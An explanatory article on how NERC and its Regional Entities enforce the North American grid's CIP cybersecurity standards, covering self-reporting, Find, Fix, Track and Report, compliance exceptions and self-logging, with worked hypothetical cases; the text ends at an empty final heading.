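# Self-reporting and lenient handling of minor violations under the North American grid's cybersecurity rules

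## Who enforces the cybersecurity rules of the North American grid?

Electric utilities in the United States and much of Canada must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are security rules for the computers and control rooms that run the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organization, writes and enforces the standards under the oversight of a US agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Utilities themselves find and report most of the known violations, and the enforcers close most of the minor ones without a fine. In effect, utilities disclose their violations in exchange for leniency. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether they come forward promptly and fix what they find. Regulators face the same problem with any company that knows far more about its own security lapses than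 an inspector could, including developers of advanced AI.

### The chain of authority

The legal basis for enforcement is section 215 of the Federal Power Act (in Title 16 of the U.S. Code), which Congress added in August 2005, two years after a blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario. Until then, the industry's reliability rules had been voluntary. Section 215 covers the "bulk-power system", which consists of the transmission network, the control systems needed to operate it, and the generation that keeps it stable. It excludes local distribution, such as the wires along a residential street, and does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii. Every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system must comply with the reliability standards, and the statutory definition of a standard expressly includes cybersecurity protection.

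A single "Electric Reliability Organization", certified by FERC, drafts the standards and files them with FERC for approval. FERC approves a standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest, and otherwise sends it back. FERC can also order the organization to produce a standard on a particular subject, though it must give due weight to the organization's technical expertise.

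FERC certified NERC for this role in 2006. NERC is a private body, and under a note to the statute, neither it nor its regional partners are US government agencies. The law requires NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates, but also to give them fair representation in choosing its directors. The industry therefore helps govern its own enforcer, with FERC's oversight as a check.

NERC in turn delegates most of the daily work to six Regional Entities. FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, updated in August 2026, names them:

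- Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO)
- Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC)
- ReliabilityFirst
- SERC Reliability Corporation, in the Southeast
- Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE)
- Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC)

Each of the six Regional Entities audits the companies in its territory and handles their violations. MRO (2026) counts more than 290 organizations in its territory, which covers Saskatchewan, Manitoba and all or parts of sixteen states. Section 215 has no force in Canada, so NERC and the Regional Entities work there under separate arrangements with provincial authorities. According to Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP*, NERC and the Regional Entities set priorities through a shared annual plan, which identifies the risks that monitoring and enforcement will focus on.

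The registered entities, the companies that must comply, are at the bottom of the chain. "Utility" is a convenient word for them, but they also include independent power plant owners and the operators that balance supply and demand across a region. FERC estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that a revised version of one CIP standard would affect 1,673 entities in the United States, 406 of them small.

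The Regional Entity assesses the violation, NERC reviews the outcome, and NERC then files a Notice of Penalty with FERC. The penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after filing. In the first thirty days, the utility may ask FERC to review the penalty, or FERC may open a review on its own initiative. FERC can then affirm the penalty, change it, set it aside or return the case to NERC. If nobody acts, the penalty takes effect, which is what usually happens. According to FERC's *Order Accepting with Conditions the Electric Reliability Organization's Petition* (2012), NERC had by then filed 561 Notices of Penalty, and FERC had sought to review one of them on its own motion. FERC can also penalize a utility directly, without going through NERC, but the Regional Entity usually decides how a utility is treated.

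### What the CIP standards require

Each CIP standard is numbered and covers one subject. For example, CIP-004 covers personnel, CIP-007 covers the management of computer systems, and CIP-013 covers suppliers. The last digit gives the version, so CIP-007-6 is the sixth version of CIP-007. A utility groups its devices into systems and classifies each system as high, medium or low impact, which determines how much it must do to comply. FERC explained in the Federal Register (2025) that these categories reflect the functions of the equipment and the risk it could pose to reliable operation. The three duties described below apply to high-impact systems and to all or some of the medium-impact ones.

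Under most requirements, a utility must have a documented process containing certain listed items, carry it out, and keep evidence that it did, normally for three years. A utility can therefore break a rule by leaving a job undone, doing it late, or having no written process for it.

Software makers publish patches, which are small updates that close security holes. A faulty patch on a machine that controls a substation could interrupt operations, so the rule gives utilities some choice about how to respond. NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires a utility to list the sources it monitors for patches and to evaluate, at least once every 35 calendar days, whether any new patches apply to its equipment. Within 35 days of completing that evaluation, the utility must either install each applicable patch or write or revise a plan to address the weakness another way by a set date. It must meet that date unless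 a designated senior manager or that manager's delegate approves an extension.

**Removing access when people leave.** Under NERC's *CIP-004-7*, a utility has 24 hours after an employee or contractor is terminated to end that person's ability to enter protected areas unescorted or to connect remotely. When someone moves to another job in the company, the utility must remove any access it decides they no longer need by the end of the day after that decision. For high-impact systems, it has 30 days to revoke a leaver's individual accounts and change any shared passwords the leaver knew. ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained* reports many violations of the 24-hour limit under the previous version of the standard, and singles out vendors' staff as a difficulty. A utility may not hear for days that a contractor has dismissed someone.

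The version of CIP-010 now in force requires a utility to keep a baseline configuration for each system, recording its operating system, installed software, open network ports and patches. The utility must authorize and document any change that departs from the baseline, then update the baseline. Without this record, a technician who finds an unfamiliar program on a control computer cannot quickly tell whether a colleague or an intruder put it there.

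This third duty will soon change. In March 2026 FERC approved eleven revised CIP standards, chiefly to accommodate virtualization, in which software imitates several separate computers on shared hardware. In that setting, a fixed list of what runs on each machine quickly goes out of date. NERC's *CIP-010-5* therefore focuses the duty on authorizing changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". Under the timetable in the Federal Register, the new versions replace the old ones in mid-2028, although a utility may adopt them earlier if it notifies its Regional Entity.

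### How one late assessment becomes a violation

Suppose a utility finishes a patch evaluation on March 1. The next is due 35 days later, on April 5. The analyst who normally does it is on leave, nobody else notices the date, and the utility does the evaluation on April 7. It finds nothing urgent. No one has attacked the system, and the power has stayed on.

The utility has violated CIP-007-6. The requirement has no grace period, and it applies even though the delay was harmless. The standard has a table of severity levels for each requirement, and it grades late evaluations by the number of days since the last one. From 35 days to just under 50, the violation is "Lower". At 50 days (April 20, in this case) it becomes "Moderate", and at 65 days (May 5) it becomes "High". The top level, "Severe", applies to a utility that has no patch process, but also to one that misses the deadline in its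 own patch plan by any length of time. These levels measure how far the utility departed from the text of the rule, which is a poor guide to danger, and the enforcers use them only as a starting point when they judge how much risk a violation posed.

These deadlines also recur often, since a 35-day cycle means at least ten evaluations a year. A utility that tracks forty patch sources on separate schedules has more than four hundred evaluation deadlines a year, not counting those for the installations and plans that follow. Even a competent utility with a good security team will miss one occasionally. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) lists patch management among the areas where noncompliance (the enforcers' general word for a confirmed or possible violation) has been rising notably.

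### How violations come to light

NERC's patch standard lists six ways the Regional Entity could learn of the missed April 5 date. A seventh is self-logging, a privilege that lets a utility record minor violations together instead of reporting each one.

| Route | What happens | Self-identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The utility notifies its Regional Entity that it may have broken a requirement | Yes |
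| Self-certification | The Regional Entity asks the utility to declare whether it complies with certain requirements, and the utility declares a failure | Yes |
| Self-log | A utility with the privilege enters a minimal-risk violation in a log that it submits periodically | Yes |
| Audit | The Regional Entity examines the utility's compliance at a planned time | No |
| Spot check | The Regional Entity checks a narrower set of requirements | No |
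| Investigation | The Regional Entity or NERC looks into a suspected violation, for instance after a disturbance on the grid | No |
| Complaint | Somebody else alleges a violation | No |

"Self-identified" is the collective term for the first three rows, which cover violations found by the utility rather than the regulator. It is broader than "self-reported". In 2011 NERC put the self-identified share of all compliance issues at seventy percent. FERC cited that figure and noted that it may include self-certifications, where the utility is answering a direct question, and self-reports made in anticipation of a scheduled audit. For example, a utility that checks its patch records a month before an audit and reports a lapse from April has identified the violation itself, but the auditors might well have found it anyway. A high self-identified share can therefore reflect preparation for audits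 as well as honesty.

### Mitigation, risk and the maximum penalty

However a violation is discovered, the utility has to mitigate it by correcting it and acting to prevent a recurrence. (The "mitigation plan" in the patch rule is different. It covers a software weakness that the utility has not yet patched.) Correcting the late evaluation is trivial, since the analyst has already done the work by April 7, but preventing a recurrence takes more thought. Rosemond, writing in *Security Patch Management* as a security analyst at Texas RE, suggests automated reminders and tools that log evaluation dates by themselves. Both are examples of internal controls, a company's own procedures for preventing, detecting and correcting violations.

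The Regional Entity also rates the violation's risk to the power system. A minimal-risk violation posed little danger to reliable operation, as many lapses in paperwork or timing do. A moderate-risk violation posed a real but limited danger. A serious-risk violation substantially harmed the system's reliability or could have. The rating largely determines what happens next, and minimal-risk violations are usually handled without a penalty.

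Despite the lenient handling of minor violations, federal law allows a penalty of up to $1,584,648 per violation, per day, according to the August 2026 online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. The maximum normally rises with inflation every January. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data for October 2025. The White House budget office left the 2025 maximums in place under its memorandum *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The maximum on the day of the penalty applies, whatever the date of the violation, according to FERC's notice of the last increase in the Federal Register.

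If the penalty is counted by the day, a patch evaluation two days late could in theory cost a utility about $3.2 million. Actual penalties are much smaller. The 561 Notices of Penalty that NERC had filed by March 2012 covered more than 3,100 violations of reliability standards of every kind. Their penalties totaled about $18 million, or under $6,000 per violation, and many were set at zero. Section 215 favors smaller penalties for minor violations that are fixed promptly, because a penalty must "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and whoever sets it must take into account the utility's efforts to remedy the violation in a timely manner.

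## Why did regulators stop penalizing every minor violation?

Even a penalty of zero dollars required a Notice of Penalty and a supporting record, and by 2011 NERC and the Regional Entities could not keep up. That September, NERC petitioned FERC for a simpler way to close minor cases. According to FERC's ruling on the petition, they had about 3,300 open matters across all the reliability standards, not only the CIP standards. About 200 new possible violations arrived each month, and they closed about 176 by dismissing them or filing a Notice of Penalty, so the backlog grew by about 24 cases a month. Even with no new violations, clearing the backlog at that rate would have taken almost nineteen months.

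NERC expected a new case to take two to three years from start to finish if nothing changed, but that estimate may have been somewhat high. In *NERC's Compliance Enforcement Initiative*, Lotterhos (2012), who directed enforcement at NERC, divided the open caseload by the number of cases completed each month. For the end of September 2011, the result was 31 months excluding dismissals and 19 months including them. The size of the backlog was a better argument for reform than its growth, which looks less steady in Lotterhos's monthly figures than the petition implied. The caseload rose by 416 over 2011, but May alone added 388, and it shrank slightly every month from June through October.

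Most of NERC's open violations at the end of 2011, 1,821 of 3,065, concerned the CIP cybersecurity standards. Lotterhos reported that in the second half of that year, enforcers took an average of 362 days from the discovery of a violation to validate that the utility had fixed it.

### How the cases piled up

The first standards became mandatory in June 2007, and NERC filed its first Notices of Penalty a year later but soon fell behind. According to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of the System Reliability and Planning Committee* (2023), NERC acknowledged in July 2009 that there was wide industry concern about violations from 2007 and 2008 for which NERC had not yet filed notices. That October, FERC agreed to accept a shorter notice for violations that posed no significant risk. This reduced the paperwork somewhat, but NERC still had to file a notice for every violation it penalized,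 even when the penalty was zero dollars. In August 2011, after five years in its role, NERC announced that it no longer thought giving every violation equal weight was the best way to protect the grid (NERC, 2011).

The standards themselves were part of the problem. FERC often approved a standard and ordered changes to it at the same time, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), a history in the *Energy Law Journal*. FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards that NERC proposed, but wanted changes to 56 of them. It then approved the first CIP standards and required 106 modifications to them. Until the changes were made, utilities had to comply with rules that FERC already thought needed work. FERC later reasoned that if so many violations posed little risk, some of the requirements probably did little to protect the grid, and it invited NERC to propose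 which ones to remove.

Seven trade associations, representing investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities, independent power producers and large industrial customers, supported NERC's petition in October 2011. They complained in a joint filing, the Edison Electric Institute's *Motion to Intervene and Comments*, that compliance "administrivia" was overwhelming utilities and that minor cases often took two years to reach FERC. NERC and the Regional Entities planned to spend about $92 million on compliance and enforcement in 2012, almost 45 percent of their combined budget. The $92 million was about five times the total penalties in the notices NERC had filed by March 2012. The associations added that utilities' own spending on this work was "without doubt" several times NERC's, but gave no figures.

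Later data supported their view that most cases were minor. Wiseman and Sullivan, in *NERC's Reliability Assurance Initiative*, reported that NERC processed 5,115 confirmed violations between June 2007 and the end of 2012. NERC judged that only 1.6 percent of them, or about 80, had a serious impact on reliability.

NERC also warned in its petition that major disturbances such as the 2003 blackout often result from several lesser mistakes that happen at the same time. A violation that is harmless by itself may therefore matter in combination with others. Under NERC's proposal, utilities would still have to fix every minor violation.

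### The 2012 approval and its conditions

NERC proposed three tracks. It would still usually handle moderate and serious risks through a Notice of Penalty, in either a full version or a shorter spreadsheet. NERC or the Regional Entity would dismiss a case if it found no violation, or if the standard did not apply to the company. The new track, Find, Fix, Track and Report (FFT), was for lesser risks that the utility had already dealt with. NERC would list these cases in a monthly spreadsheet, without a penalty or a formal finding of violation, and they would stay in the utility's compliance history.

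In one example Lotterhos gives from the CIP standards, a utility reported that it had no documented procedure for managing software patches, although its staff had been patching informally with the help of a program that looked for weaknesses. The utility set up a tracking system, and the enforcers closed the case as an FFT. NERC submitted the first 117 FFT cases along with the petition. It filed Notices of Penalty for 102 other violations the same day, so the new track already handled more than half of the cases.

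FERC approved the program on March 15, 2012, with several conditions. It limited FFT to minimal-risk violations because it had little experience of how the Regional Entities (then eight) would rate risk. NERC had wanted to include moderate risks as well. The restriction had little practical effect, since NERC had labeled only 19 of the 428 cases submitted by then as moderate.

FERC was stricter about repairs. An officer of the utility who knew about the repair had to sign an affidavit that it was complete. NERC had been willing to consider a second FFT if the utility turned out not to have fixed the problem, but FERC refused. The case would have to go forward as a Notice of Penalty, and the violation would run from the day it first occurred, not the day the failed repair was discovered. Because the maximum penalty accrues daily, the earlier start date would increase the amount the utility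 could owe.

NERC also wanted to keep the utilities' names confidential. FERC required it to publish them, arguing that other companies would learn from the cases and that publicity would add accountability and deterrence. FERC made an exception for cybersecurity incidents and for information that could endanger the grid. According to FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2013), the Regional Entities withheld the utility's identity in FFT cases involving the CIP standards. The public could therefore read about a lapse in patching without learning which utility was responsible, so publicity could do little to deter CIP violations, which made up most of the total.

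FERC gave itself 60 days to decide whether to review a case, twice as long as for a Notice of Penalty, because it expected to receive cases in large monthly batches. After that the case would be closed unless the utility had obtained FFT treatment by misrepresenting the facts.

FERC worried that leniency would make utilities "less vigilant in their internal reviews and self-reporting". It did not explain how, but if a minor violation carries no penalty even when an auditor finds it, a utility gains less by finding it first. Lotterhos instead expected the new track to encourage utilities to find and fix problems sooner. FERC told NERC to count self-reporting in a utility's favor when choosing cases for FFT, but did not limit FFT to self-reported violations. About half of the FFT cases filed by January 2012 concerned violations found through audits or other outside checks. FERC asked NERC to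 report after a year on whether the number of self-reports had changed, and the results differed by region.

None of the commenters opposed the program, but some utilities wanted better terms. The PPL Companies, a utility group, asked FERC to keep FFT cases out of a company's compliance history. FERC refused, noting that a utility could decline FFT treatment and contest the allegation. Others worried that regions would treat similar companies differently. The trade associations raised this complaint again a few months later. In its *Order on Compliance Filing* (2012), FERC shared the concern but did not impose standard forms.

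### The changes of 2013 and the officer's signature

In March 2013 NERC asked for five changes, citing a year of results. It was filing an average of 151.25 violations a month, up from 102.5 before the program, and open cases from before 2011 had fallen by about 80 percent. FERC staff had also sampled 100 of roughly 820 FFT cases and concluded that all 100 were suitable for FFT treatment. FERC accepted that the program was reducing the backlog but was less satisfied with the evidence on reliability, for which NERC had offered few specifics. NERC had also found that the regions were still assessing risk inconsistently.

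FERC approved four of the changes that June. The enforcers could then use FFT for a "limited pool" of moderate-risk violations, such as those where the penalty would have been low or zero and the utility had strong internal controls. FERC asked for a report within a year on how this had worked, and it approved the wider scope again in September 2014.

Utilities also no longer had to finish a repair before receiving FFT treatment. Some repairs must wait until equipment is out of service, and NERC did not want to hold cases open for them. FERC saw that the old rule had given utilities a reason to fix things quickly, so it required them to finish repairs within 90 days of the date of posting. A utility that missed the deadline would lose its FFT treatment, and the enforcers would treat the lapse as a continuing violation.

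The other two changes reduced NERC's own work. NERC had been spending about a month and a half on each monthly filing. Under the changes, the Regional Entities would post their cases on a common website, and NERC would check a representative sample during the 60-day window instead of reviewing every case beforehand. The sample had to include cases with unfinished repairs.

FERC rejected only the fifth request, which was to drop the officer's affidavit when the Regional Entity had already verified the repair. NERC had tried to loosen this requirement once before, but in May 2012 FERC refused to let other employees or authorized representatives sign in an officer's place.

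NERC argued that senior managers do more for reliability by supporting a good compliance program than by signing affidavits for individual repairs. The trade associations agreed and said that the affidavits could distract from more important work. A signature does add little proof once a regulator has confirmed the repair, but FERC also wanted the affidavits to ensure that senior managers learned about violations in their own company and knew personally that someone had fixed them. FERC already treated the active involvement of senior management as a sign of a good compliance program, and it found that NERC had not shown the burden to be excessive. Neither side produced data on how much time the affidavits took or whether they changed what managers did.

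### A lighter track and self-logging

FFT had removed the penalty, but each case still went through an enforcement process and into the utility's compliance history. In November 2014 NERC proposed to go further with its Reliability Assurance Initiative. NERC told FERC that about 70 percent of the noncompliance in 2013 and 2014 had posed minimal risk, and it wanted to spend less time on those cases. Under the initiative, the Regional Entities would also fit their audits to each company's risks and internal controls instead of using the same list for every company.

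NERC proposed that minimal-risk violations could be handled as compliance exceptions, with no formal enforcement action or penalty. The utility would still have to fix the violation, normally within twelve months of learning that it would be handled this way. The violation would generally not count against the utility when enforcers set a later penalty. NERC argued that repeated minor violations are not always a bad sign, since a utility that finds ten small lapses may have better controls than one that finds none.

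NERC also proposed self-logging for utilities with a good record and sound management. The Regional Entity would normally review a utility's log every three months and presume that the entries qualified as compliance exceptions.

FERC approved the initiative on February 19, 2015, in its *Order on Electric Reliability Organization Reliability Assurance Initiative*, again with conditions. NERC had relied on a general clause in its rules that let it depart from normal enforcement procedures. FERC had understood that clause to cover limited circumstances, but the new tracks would handle a large share of all cases. FERC therefore required NERC to write the main elements into its rules and to seek approval for significant changes. Its conditions for compliance exceptions did not include the officer's affidavit it had defended in 2013.

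Self-logging worried FERC more because utilities would in effect regulate themselves with minimal oversight, and some might go more than six years without an audit. FERC ruled that a Regional Entity must formally review a utility's internal controls before letting it self-log. It also limited how far the enforcers could disregard old compliance exceptions. If a utility didn't properly fix a violation treated as a compliance exception, and this contributed to a later serious violation, the enforcers would have to take the earlier case into account. If a utility violated the same or a closely related requirement again, they would reconsider whether it should keep getting lenient treatment.

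The industry supported the initiative but split over whether to publish individual cases. NERC wanted to send the individual compliance exceptions to FERC in confidence, arguing that publication could damage a company's reputation over a trivial matter. Two of the seven trade associations from 2011, representing investor-owned utilities and competitive power suppliers, agreed. The other five, representing public and cooperative utilities, transmission-dependent utilities and large customers, wanted publication for at least two years so that companies could learn from the cases and trust the enforcers. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the transmission grid in much of the central United States, feared that utilities would hesitate to log ambiguous problems if the logs became public.

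FERC ordered publication and gave utilities' names in CIP cases the same protection as under FFT. It pointed out that the enforcers had handled more than 2,000 violations as FFTs since 2011 and that publication did not seem to have burdened utilities. This was reasonable evidence about burden, but it did not resolve the grid operator's objection, because no one can tell from a count of reported violations how many utilities chose not to report.

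NERC had also promised that the initiative would save effort and speed up the detection and repair of minor violations. It proposed seven measures of success, but FERC found that none had clearly defined metrics. In its *Order Conditionally Accepting Compliance Filings* (2015), issued that November, FERC told NERC to develop better metrics and suggested, as one example, the time utilities took to find and fix violations. It also told NERC to drop a measure called "regulator trust" as too subjective. FERC required utilities to keep their evidence on compliance exceptions for at least 18 months, instead of the 12 NERC had proposed, so that it would still be available for review. Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur voted for the order but warned against too much oversight of the initiative. LaFleur wrote that it had grown out of years of complaints that reliability work was "bogged down in paperwork",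 and that FERC should not make NERC justify it repeatedly.

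## What happens to a violation that a utility reports today?

Compliance exceptions have since become the usual way to close a case. They accounted for 74 percent of the outcomes submitted to FERC between January 2020 and early November 2024, according to the *Supplemental Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024). A utility with a minor violation can now predict fairly well how the case will end, though not how long it will take. A hypothetical case shows the steps.

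A contractor maintains the computers in a utility's control center. On the afternoon of July 6, 2026, it dismisses a technician who has a badge for the building and a remote login. CIP-004-7 gives the utility 24 hours to cut off both. The contractor notifies the utility immediately, but addresses the message to a project manager who retired in May, and nobody reads it. In a quarterly check on August 18, an analyst at the utility compares the access list with the contractor's current staff roster and finds the technician still on the list. The analyst disables the badge and the login within the hour, but the utility has already been in violation for six weeks.

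### From discovery to self-report

The utility first looks for other instances of the same problem, which the enforcers call checking the "extent of condition". It checks all 80 contractor accounts and finds a second person, whose badge stayed active three days too long. It also pulls the door and login records, which show that neither person used their access after leaving.

The Regional Entities give different advice on how soon to report. Texas RE encourages utilities to send preliminary information, typically within three months of discovery, and to supply the rest as they learn it. It also suggests that utilities call first if they are unsure whether they have broken a rule. According to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) for July, utilities should report any new violation immediately. The utility in this case reports on September 14, almost four weeks after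 discovery, which is well within the usual time in Texas but would be hard to call immediate under ReliabilityFirst's guidance.

The utility submits its report through Align, the online system that NERC and the Regional Entities share. NERC's user guide for self-reports, updated in October 2024, lists six kinds of information that a report should contain.

| What the report should cover | The utility's answer |
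|---|---|
| What happened, how the utility found out, and what was affected | Two contractors' staff kept access after leaving. The quarterly check revealed the first case and a wider search the second. |
| Cause | The utility relied on one employee's inbox for news of departures. |
| Extent of condition, with the method and results | Staff compared all 80 contractor accounts with current rosters and found one additional case. |
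| Duration | Six weeks for the technician, three days for the second person. |
| Risk, and anything that reduced it | Neither person used the access, and the technician had handed back the device needed for remote login. |
| Mitigation, including steps against a recurrence | The utility removed the access and is changing how it learns of departures. |

The cause is the easiest item to get wrong. "The contractor wrote to the wrong person" describes the event, not its cause. If the utility only gives the contractor a new address, the same thing can happen when the next manager leaves. Utilities and Regional Entities can now also choose from a standard list of causes, which NERC introduced so that it could compare cases across regions. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) reports that enforcers had by then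 coded about 1,800 closed cases. Failed preventive controls and missing or deficient procedures together made up more than 40 percent of the causes. The retired manager's inbox would count as a failed preventive control.

### Screening, questions and assessment

Under NERC's Rules of Procedure, the Regional Entity starts with a preliminary screen, checking whether the utility is registered, whether the requirement applied to it at the time, and whether the report duplicates an existing case. It does not yet decide whether the utility broke the rule or how serious the violation is. Since an update to Align on June 27, 2026, a report passes the screen automatically if the Regional Entity has not acted within ten business days, as ReliabilityFirst told its utilities. The contractor case would therefore pass by September 28. The Regional Entity can still delay the case at the next stage.

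Enforcement staff then review the facts and send the utility requests for information. They might ask for the door records, the contractor's email, or proof that the technician could not have logged in without the device. They also look at the utility's earlier violations. WECC's *Enforcement Fundamentals*, a training course for utilities, lists compliance history among the topics a good report should cover, in addition to the six items in NERC's guide.

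NERC told FERC in 2024 that these requests had become excessive. When NERC or FERC staff asked a question about one case, the Regional Entities would add it to their requests in other cases. Over the years, the files came to include a lot of information that nobody needed to judge a minor violation. Compliance exceptions took more than 16 months on average from the utility's first report to the submission to FERC, so a utility's staff could still be answering questions about a badge they had deactivated long before.

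Once the Regional Entity has enough information, it rates the risk. It rates this one as minimal, mainly because neither person used the access and the utility found the problem itself.

### The five possible outcomes

The risk rating usually decides the track, though a bad compliance history can push a minor violation onto a harsher one.

| Outcome | Eligible cases | Penalty possible? | Repair deadline | Who reviews it | Can it be reopened? |
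|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | No violation, or a requirement that did not apply | No | None | The Regional Entity, under NERC's oversight | New facts can start a new case |
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk, with no aggravating factors | No | Twelve months after submission to FERC | The Regional Entity, then NERC and FERC, which has 60 days | After 60 days, only if the utility materially misrepresented the facts |
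| Find, Fix, Track and Report (FFT) | Minimal risk and some moderate risk | No | 90 days after posting, under FERC's 2013 order | The same bodies, also with 60 days for FERC | For misrepresentation, or if the utility misses the repair deadline |
| Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty | Mostly moderate risk | Yes, but it may be zero | Dates set in the mitigation plan | The Regional Entity and NERC, then FERC, which has 30 days | FERC's window closes after 30 days unless a review has begun |
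| Full Notice of Penalty | Mostly serious risk, or a complicated or disputed case | Yes, up to the legal maximum | Dates set in the mitigation plan | The same bodies, also with 30 days for FERC | As for the spreadsheet version |

Different facts would have changed how the contractor case was handled. If the technician's access had reached only low-impact equipment, the 24-hour rule would not have applied, and the Regional Entity would have dismissed the case. If the utility had reported the same problem two years earlier and its fix had failed, the Regional Entity might have chosen FFT or a spreadsheet notice. If the technician had logged in after being dismissed and changed the settings on a control computer, the utility could have expected a full Notice of Penalty.

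According to Texas RE, a utility can also contest the alleged violation, the proposed penalty or the repair that the enforcers want. It can request settlement talks at any time until the Regional Entity files the violation with NERC. A utility has little to contest in a compliance exception.

### Repair and closing

A utility must describe its repair even when there is no penalty. Texas RE accepts either a formal mitigation plan or a description of the steps taken. In the contractor case, a description is enough. That utility now has contractors send departure notices to a mailbox that several people monitor, gets a fresh roster from each contractor every week, and sets contractors' logins to expire after 60 days unless a manager renews them. The last step matters most because it works even if the contractor forgets to send a notice.

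The utility had removed the access before it filed the report, which is common. According to NERC, utilities had finished mitigation before reporting in 43 percent of the cases submitted from 2020 to early November 2024. The new mailbox and the expiry dates take a few weeks longer, well within the twelve months.

The Regional Entity then has to judge whether these measures address the cause. For a minor case, it relies heavily on what the utility tells it. James Robb, NERC's president, said at a FERC conference in 2024 that utilities find their own violations and assure the enforcers that they have dealt with them, and that the enforcers "check on that later".

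As part of the later check, NERC and FERC staff jointly review a sample of compliance exceptions and FFT cases each year. For one review, NERC requested evidence from the Regional Entities in late 2024 and evaluated it in the first half of 2025. The review found no issues with either program, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025). A sample can show whether the Regional Entities are rating risk sensibly and keeping proper records, but not how many violations utilities leave unreported.

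NERC submits compliance exceptions to FERC in monthly batches. If FERC does nothing for 60 days, the case closes. At the average pace of the early 2020s, NERC would submit the contractor case in January 2028, and the case would close that March, about 20 months after the technician left.

The public will never see the violation, even though FERC insisted in 2015 on publishing compliance exceptions. Texas RE notes that NERC stopped posting even redacted versions of CIP cases after a joint paper by FERC and NERC staff. An attacker could have used the old postings to look for common weaknesses or to guess which utility had them. But another utility with the same problem, a retired manager's inbox, can no longer read about this case. NERC promises to share general trends, including the results of its cause codes. Those will show that preventive controls often fail, but they won't explain how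 the control failed in this case.

### Self-logging

A utility with enough minor violations may prefer to log them. ReliabilityFirst's *Self Reports & Self Logs* gives the main benefit as a rebuttable presumption that a logged violation of minimal risk will become a compliance exception. The Regional Entity can still decide otherwise, but it needs a reason. ReliabilityFirst adds that utilities gain practice in assessing risk and supplying the information enforcers need.

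The utility has to apply, and the Regional Entity then formally reviews its internal controls for finding violations, assessing their risk, and correcting them. Texas RE requires "sufficiently institutionalized" processes for all three, so relying on one diligent analyst is not enough. In the contractor case, reviewers could ask whether the quarterly roster check takes place when that analyst is away, who decided that the lapse posed little risk and on what evidence, and whether earlier repairs had held. MRO's *Self-Logging Program* allows additional questions about the same three subjects if the application leaves gaps.

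The self-logging review is separate from the broader evaluation of internal controls that a Regional Entity may use to plan its audits. In its November 2015 order, FERC recorded NERC's explanation of the difference. A utility can ask for the self-logging review at any time, and the review would usually take place outside an audit. The Regional Entity may combine the two as long as it follows the self-logging method in full.

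A log entry must contain at least as much information as an ordinary self-report and its mitigation plan. It must describe the facts, how the utility discovered the violation, the risk, and the repair. In Texas, utilities submit their logs every quarter. A self-logging utility there would have entered the contractor case in its July to September log and submitted it after the quarter ended, along with anything else it had found.

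The Regional Entity reviews every entry and checks three things:

- whether the description is sufficient
- whether the minimal-risk rating is justified and reasonable
- whether the repair is appropriate and adequate

An entry can fail because information is unclear or missing, because the facts do not support the rating, or because the repair is too weak. A series of violations with similar causes is one sign of a weak repair. The Regional Entity can then help the utility correct the entry, move that violation to another track, or restrict or revoke the utility's right to self-log. FERC did not set a number of bad entries that triggers any of these responses, so the Regional Entity decides when a utility has lost its trust.

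Self-logging saves less writing than its name suggests because each violation still needs the same facts and analysis. The utility benefits mostly from submitting violations together and knowing their likely outcome. That might be worthwhile for a large utility with dozens of late patch evaluations and access removals a year, but a small one with two violations a year has little reason to go through the entry review.

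In May 2020, the enforcers opened the program to every utility for violations related to its COVID-19 response, including those of moderate risk. They renewed this arrangement several times, and NERC's *ERO Enterprise Issues Extension of Self-Logging Program Expansion* extended it through December 2021. The program is again limited to minimal-risk violations at utilities that have passed the review.

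### Shorter files for compliance exceptions

NERC set out its plan to speed up compliance exceptions in the November 2024 filing where it complained about the growing files. Regional Entities would use a common template based on the six items in the self-report guide, and include only the information needed to judge the risk, the choice of track and the repair. NERC aims to process all compliance exceptions in an average of 180 days. At that pace, it would submit the contractor case in March 2027 instead of January 2028, and the case would close in May 2027.

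The plan NERC filed is more cautious than what Robb had suggested at the FERC conference a few weeks earlier. Robb said enforcers could look at one in ten minimal-risk violations, and later perhaps one in 25. Under the plan, Regional Entities still investigate and rate every case, and FERC keeps its 60-day review. NERC described the shorter submissions as the only change. The plan therefore needed no amendment to the Rules of Procedure, and NERC asked FERC only to accept the filing.

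A shorter write-up may not be enough to cut the average time from 16 months to six. Asking fewer questions should help a great deal if unnecessary ones cause most of the delay, as NERC argued, but a better template will help less if cases mostly wait because the Regional Entities have too few staff. NERC acknowledged that caseloads and staffing differ among the regions, and it did not set a date for reaching the six-month target.

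NERC's main evidence that shorter files would be safe was its record with FERC. Of the 4,884 compliance exceptions it had processed since 2020, it had withdrawn only 13 at the request of FERC staff, which it called a success rate of 99.7 percent. This is a good sign, but the Regional Entities achieved it with the long files. FERC staff who see less of each case will have less to object to, so a low withdrawal rate under the new system would be weaker evidence that the ratings are right. That makes the annual sample more important, because its reviewers ask for the underlying evidence.

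In early 2025 NERC published the self-report form so that utilities could see every field before opening a case, and began to examine whether the Regional Entities screen and close cases consistently. In February 2026 it issued a guide to how the enforcers assess internal controls and an eighth version of the manual for compliance and enforcement staff, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) for that month. The automatic screen followed in June.

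The backlog persists, at least in the West. WECC reported in February 2026 that it had processed 41 percent of its older cases and 45 percent of its new ones during 2025. Some of the new cases must have arrived late in the year, but that does not explain the backlog of older ones.

### Grace periods for new standards

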